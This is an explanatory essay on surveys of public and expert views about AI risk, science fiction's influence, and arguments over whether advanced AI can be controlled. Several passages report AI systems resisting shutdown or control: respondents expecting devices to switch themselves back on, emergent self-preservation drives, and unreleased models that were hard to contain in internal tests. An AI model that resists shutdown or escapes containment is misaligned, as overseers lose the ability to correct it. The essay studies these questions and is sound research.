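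People who mentioned science fiction were about as supportive of AI as everyone else. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger or as a source of progress. About 3% of the sample mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. These results fit Young and Carpenter's finding that people seldom cite fiction as a reason for their fears. They contrast with the Budapest interviews, in which most students brought up science fiction after the interviewers asked them to imagine extreme futures.

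### What single surveys add

A one-time survey can show whether viewers and non-viewers differ, but not why. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans online in spring 2020 and asked what AI could do. About 19% said AI could take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe this.

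Nader and colleagues found more differences between people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically and those who didn't. Among those with a clear view about AI, 83% of the first group were optimistic, compared with 64% of the second. The first group was also slightly more likely to believe that AI could take over the world (24% compared with 19%). Nader and colleagues report that difference as significant, but chance could easily produce it in groups of that size. Even if it is real, people who already believed in a takeover may have judged the portrayals realistic for that reason.

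The AI in *2001* seemed realistic to 44% of respondents and unrealistic to 35%, while the AI in the *Terminator* films seemed realistic to 35% and unrealistic to 49%. A participant in one of the study's focus groups, who had seen clips from several films, thought a real catastrophe was more likely to come from an AI that destroyed the world by accident while trying to "optimize some product", which is Wiener's worry about machines that follow instructions too literally. A viewer can therefore take the possibility of an AI disaster seriously without believing a film's account of how it would happen.

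People report more influence from fiction than these comparisons would suggest. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 121 volunteers, collected in January and February 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. All but 8 said that science fiction had influenced their views of AI, and 16 said it had done so "extremely". But the researchers had recruited them partly through online forums about science fiction and AI, and about a third had doctorates. The influence doesn't seem to have made most of them pessimistic, since 59% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives.

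Several other surveys link science fiction with favourable attitudes:

- *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary evidence that people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots.
- *Artists or art thieves?* covers 1,035 Americans surveyed in 2022. Science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI-generated art, but also more likely to believe that image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.
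- In a survey of 1,015 Americans in February 2024, frequent viewers were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers. Viewers who felt immersed in science fiction were more supportive of making other planets habitable.

The 2024 survey is one of the few done since ChatGPT was released, but it wasn't about AI. The survey of attitudes to AI art suggests that science fiction could make people both more excited about a technology and more likely to expect it to do harm.

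*Shaping Machines in Our Image*, a 2026 study by Negi, Negi and colleagues, found a similar mixture of attitudes among 151 students at an Indian university. The students were optimistic about AI in healthcare and automation but worried about misuse and loss of control. The study was exploratory and can't show whether films caused either attitude.

Reviews of this research differ. Duan and colleagues conclude that negative portrayals increase fear and distrust of AI, a stronger claim than the larger studies support. Brewer and colleagues' results fit better with Pintér's view that the effect depends on context.

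### Why the effect is hard to isolate

People choose what they watch, so someone who loves gadgets may watch a lot of science fiction and also support AI, even if the films have no influence. Researchers can allow for age, sex, education and earlier opinions, as Brewer and colleagues did, but not for everything that draws people to the genre. Their study also measured only changes over six months. If films shape people's views in childhood, most of the effect on these adults would have happened long before the first interview.

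Another obstacle is that few people have avoided these stories. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked 1,021 adults by telephone to choose the best of seven films about AI, including *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. Kelley and colleagues report that 19% had seen none of the seven. That figure overstates how many had seen no such films at all, because the list left out *2001* and *The Matrix*. People also pick up the plots from jokes and conversations, as some of the Budapest students had.

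Studies could miss a real effect because nearly everyone has seen some science fiction about AI. If seeing *The Terminator* once made people permanently more worried about AI, and seeing more films like it added nothing, frequent and occasional viewers would be equally worried, and a survey comparing them would find no effect. Experiments have a similar problem, because most people in the comparison group have already seen a film about a dangerous machine.

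However, this argument can't explain sudden changes. *The Terminator* had been famous for almost 40 years when American concern about AI rose sharply in the first half of 2023. Films may have affected how people imagined the danger, but something else must have prompted the rise.

Most of these studies measure support for AI, fear of it or willingness to use it, rather than whether people think it can be controlled. Nader and colleagues came closer by asking about AI taking over the world, but someone could think AI capable of a takeover and still expect people to prevent it. In 2016, CBS News asked more directly about control, with a question about putting an "off button" on every device with AI. While 68% thought this a good idea and 13% thought it unnecessary, 15% called it pointless because the devices would turn themselves back on. The poll was partly a joke, and included a question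 about where to hide from a robot army. The results also aren't broken down by whether people had seen the films, so they don't show whether viewers have less faith in an off switch.

Newer experiments haven't filled this gap. In 2026, Hou and colleagues measured beliefs about loss of control, but they had people read articles warning about real risks rather than fiction. A more useful experiment would randomly assign people to watch a film with a friendly AI, a film without any AI, or *2001*. Researchers would then ask them, immediately and some months later, whether engineers could switch off a system more capable than themselves.

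### Reagan, Biden and their films

People often say that two American presidents changed policy after watching a film. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer tries to launch real nuclear missiles. The officers can't switch it off, because the missile silos would respond as if an attack had destroyed their headquarters.

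According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwarfare, Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

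The film does seem to have prompted Reagan's question, and so influenced what he paid attention to, but the answer came from officials. Some experts had known about the weakness for years, including the engineer Willis Ware, who had warned about it in 1967 and later advised the film's writers. The film was also about loss of control, but the directive dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers rather than with a computer that might start a war by itself.

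The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden's opinion of AI is weaker. In the summer of 2023, he and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and evades every government that wants to control it. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

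Biden had already joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May and met AI experts in San Francisco in June, before the film opened in July. He had also seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, according to the same report. The film may have made him more worried, but the government was already working on AI policy and could well have produced a similar order without it.

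Stories like these also give a biased picture of how often films influence leaders, because people remember the film that came before a decision and forget the rest. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and few of them led to a directive.

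## How the public's answers compare with those of AI researchers

In surveys, AI researchers expect much more good from AI than the public does, but many also doubt that people could always switch off an AI system that misbehaved. This comparison is an imperfect check on whether the public's fears are reasonable, because surveyors have rarely asked both groups the same question about control, and most of the researchers they invite don't reply.

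### Surveys from 1972 to 2023

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, four years after *2001* came out. One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

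In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts to assume that machines would one day do most jobs at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% between five possible outcomes for humanity. On average, the experts gave 31% to bad outcomes, including 18% to an existential catastrophe, but the survey did not mention control.

These averages depend heavily on who replied. The researchers invited four groups. People who attended conferences on human-level AI gave catastrophe an average probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The conference attendees also had the highest response rate and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. If each group had been weighted by the number of people invited, the average probability of catastrophe would have been about 12%.

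In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues report an October 2023 survey that asked about control. The 2,778 respondents were researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. Randomly chosen groups estimated the probability that one of the following would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

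| Cause in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers are inconsistent, because inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. The difference between the first and third averages is probably not due to chance, and the same survey in 2022 found a difference in the same direction. Researchers seem to find a disaster more likely when the question describes how it would happen, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that vivid details make a story more believable.

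The 10% is also not an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI. A researcher who expected people to lose control of a system and regain it a week later, after it had done great damage, could still have answered 0%.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what the most advanced AI systems would be like in 2043. Most thought it likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals (82%) and would often surprise people (69%). Taking actions to gain power was the only one of 11 traits that the median researcher rated below an even chance. Most researchers therefore expected AI that pursues its goals in unexpected ways, like Wiener's bottle factory, more than AI that seeks power, like Skynet.

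### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking whether control is possible. The survey's 111 respondents were mostly academics, with some engineers and a few AI safety researchers. They rated several statements about future AI:

- 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".
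- 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own.
- 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.
- 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.
- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Experts who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that people could turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool" and contrasts it with "AI as an uncontrollable agent". But many experts don't fit neatly into either group. At least 20% must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

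A tool can also get out of control without becoming an agent. Chin and colleagues argue that AI could cause enough disruption to leave nobody in control, including the AI.

Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were more confident that AI can be turned off. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about the risks comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and the 15% is only about four people.

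Reading about AI safety during the survey did not clearly change the experts' opinions. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Only 87 people completed that part, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

These results can't be compared directly with the American polls, which asked whether people wanted an off switch, not whether one would always work.

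### Misuse and misalignment

Like the public, experts rank misuse above AI acting alone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (27%), a category that covers people using AI to do harm.

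The experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For misalignment, the average was about 17% if governments and companies carried on as before and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. For weapons and cyberattacks, the corresponding figures were 21% and 12%.

A loss of $100 billion is far less severe than human extinction, so these numbers aren't comparable with the estimates that Grace and colleagues collected. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, perhaps because people filling in a scale are reluctant to give the worst outcome a probability near zero. Only experts who knew about a particular risk estimated its probability, and people who specialise in misalignment are probably more worried about it than other researchers.

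### Questions put to both groups

The best direct comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In the second half of 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who lived in the United States and had presented or published at AI conferences.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
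| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

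The public and experts disagree most about benefits and jobs, but experts aren't always more optimistic. They were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%). Most experts therefore agreed with Ron Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator*, about the outlook for his job.

Both groups wanted more control over AI in their own lives, for example over whether they can opt out of facial recognition at an airport, which is different from engineers' control of a highly capable system. Pew Research Center's full results also show a difference among those who did not say they wanted more control. Most of these experts were comfortable with the control they had (38% of all experts), while these members of the public were more often unsure (26% of the whole public) than comfortable (19%).

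Researchers were divided on the pace of AI development. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The public seems keener to slow down, since 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But that poll came three years later and used different wording, which may explain some of the gap.

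In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The questions were about AI systems that can feel and perceive, like HAL as Clarke portrays it. Among the public, 59% agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experiences and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 25% of researchers.

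One would expect people who had learned about AI from films to link consciousness with danger, but this was also the more common view among researchers. The question asked respondents to compare two kinds of AI, so their answers don't show how dangerous they consider either one. The groups differed more on what to do. For example, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with experiences, compared with 17% of researchers.

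Comparing less carefully chosen groups can exaggerate such differences. The audience at a Harvard event about existential risk answered a slightly altered version of Grace and colleagues' first question with a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend. The question also asked about "unimpeded" AI development, which may have made extinction seem more likely.

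### Why the surveyed experts may not be typical

Most researchers who receive these surveys don't answer them.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Grace and colleagues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Pew Research Center | 7,933 | 1,013 | 13% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

A survey with a low response rate can still be useful. Pew Research Center puts the cumulative response rate for its survey of the public at just 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, but pollsters can weight the public's answers to match census figures. Nobody has equivalent figures for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who responded.

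Weighting could matter a great deal, because experts' views differ by gender and employer. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Experts at universities were more likely than those in private companies to distrust companies' use of AI (60% compared with 39%). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers who answered a 2019 survey were more likely to be academics than those who didn't, and had published less or been cited less. If later surveys have the same pattern, they underrepresent people at the companies that build the most advanced systems.

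Interest in the subject can also affect who replies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he considered it biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then did, too few to show whether other sceptics had stayed away. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping their survey invitation vague and offering a $50 reward, and they found no sign of a large bias.

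Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would not necessarily predict the future well. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116. The first date had moved 13 years closer in one year. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked.

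### Arguments that control is impossible

Some researchers think AI more capable than people can never be fully controlled, however hard engineers try. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), based their case on a theorem in computer science. In simplified form, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose engineers had a perfect checker, a program that could examine any other program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
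2. Take any harmless program and add an instruction at the end that does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the original one finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether the original finishes or runs forever.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

The main objection is that engineers don't need a perfect checker. They could use one that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it clears. Turing's theorem also rules out a program that detects every fault in aircraft software, but engineers can still prove useful things about a particular autopilot. But nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of large AI models, so a cautious checker would probably return "don't know" for all of them, and companies would have to stop using them or accept the risk.

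In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy lists four types of control, including literal obedience. He argues that if someone orders a perfectly obedient machine to disobey, it can neither follow the order nor ignore it without contradiction. This shows that no machine can obey every conceivable order, but passengers in a self-driving car only need it to stop when they tell it to.

Yampolskiy also argues, more practically, that nobody has shown that people can control a system more intelligent than themselves, and that those who want to build one should have to show this first. Critics can reply that the lack of a proof doesn't make control impossible. That is a good reply to the claim that control is impossible, but a weak reason to build such a system before knowing whether people can control it.

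### Arguments that control is achievable or the worry misplaced

Other researchers think control is achievable with enough work. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, and others are trying to supervise capable systems with the help of other AI systems. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers read a summary of Russell's argument. Of those asked, 54% called the problem it describes very important or one of the most important in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in the field. In a separate question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

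The main objection to this view is that the work may not be finished in time. A company that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study named competition between developers as one of the most severe risks. Methods that work on today's systems may also fail on more capable ones, which engineers can't test until they have built them.

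A third group thinks the worry is misplaced. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people wrongly expect intelligent machines to want power. In their view, humans and other animals evolved a survival instinct that can lead them to dominate others, but machines did not evolve and have no such instinct. The usual reply is Russell's point about fetching coffee, which doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

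Others in this group think sufficiently capable AI is too far away to matter. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was too distant to be worth worrying about. Researchers have revised their forecasts quickly, which is a good reason not to rely on that view.

Well-known experts' estimates of the risk reflect these disagreements. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe ranging from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. The numbers come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. They are personal guesses, and people with striking opinions are more likely to appear on such a list than researchers who have never given a number.

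### Judgements from late 2026

The most detailed recent assessment concerns present-day systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. In a review published in October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

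If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, it could rise as they improve. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had far more powerful models they had not released. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

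The claim about "many employees" isn't based on a survey, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, these employees have seen systems that the academics in most expert surveys have not. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, which is true of any system that its operators struggle to contain.

### Whether researchers' views are independent of fiction

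Researchers have seen the same films as everyone else, so their opinions may not be an independent check on the public's. One way to look for fiction's influence on researchers is to count how often they cite it. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) searched 5,812 papers from the leading conference on human-computer interaction for "science fiction" and its variants. The term appeared in 83 papers, and 52 of those, about 1% of all the papers searched, used it in a way that mattered to the research.

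Only 10 of the 52 papers were about robots or AI. One, a 2009 study of conflict between people and machines, took its title from HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors and mentioned the deaths of the crew. For another, researchers interviewed 22 people who had attended a match of the board game Go between a human and a computer, and most of the interviewees described AI by mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001*.

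Jordan and colleagues' search would have missed a paper that mentioned HAL but never used the words "science fiction". They suspect that the citations reflect only a fraction of fiction's influence. Their study also covers people who design gestures and displays, often drawing on films, rather than people who estimate the risks of AI.

In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. One of Field's respondents said the main misconception is that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies".

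Films may also make researchers less worried. Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as *The Terminator*, are better known than the technical arguments, even among AI experts. An expert who thinks safety researchers are warning about killer robots may dismiss them without reading their work. Vicsek and Pinter feared that the public might do the same.

Fiction matters more for researchers' estimates of risk than for their arguments. Anyone can check Alfonseca and colleagues' reasoning step by step, regardless of which films those researchers had seen. Nobody can check a researcher's judgement that the risk is 10% in this way, and vivid stories could have raised or lowered that figure.

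*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to Grace and colleagues' first question. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. But their training data includes stories about HAL, so their answers are not an independent opinion either.
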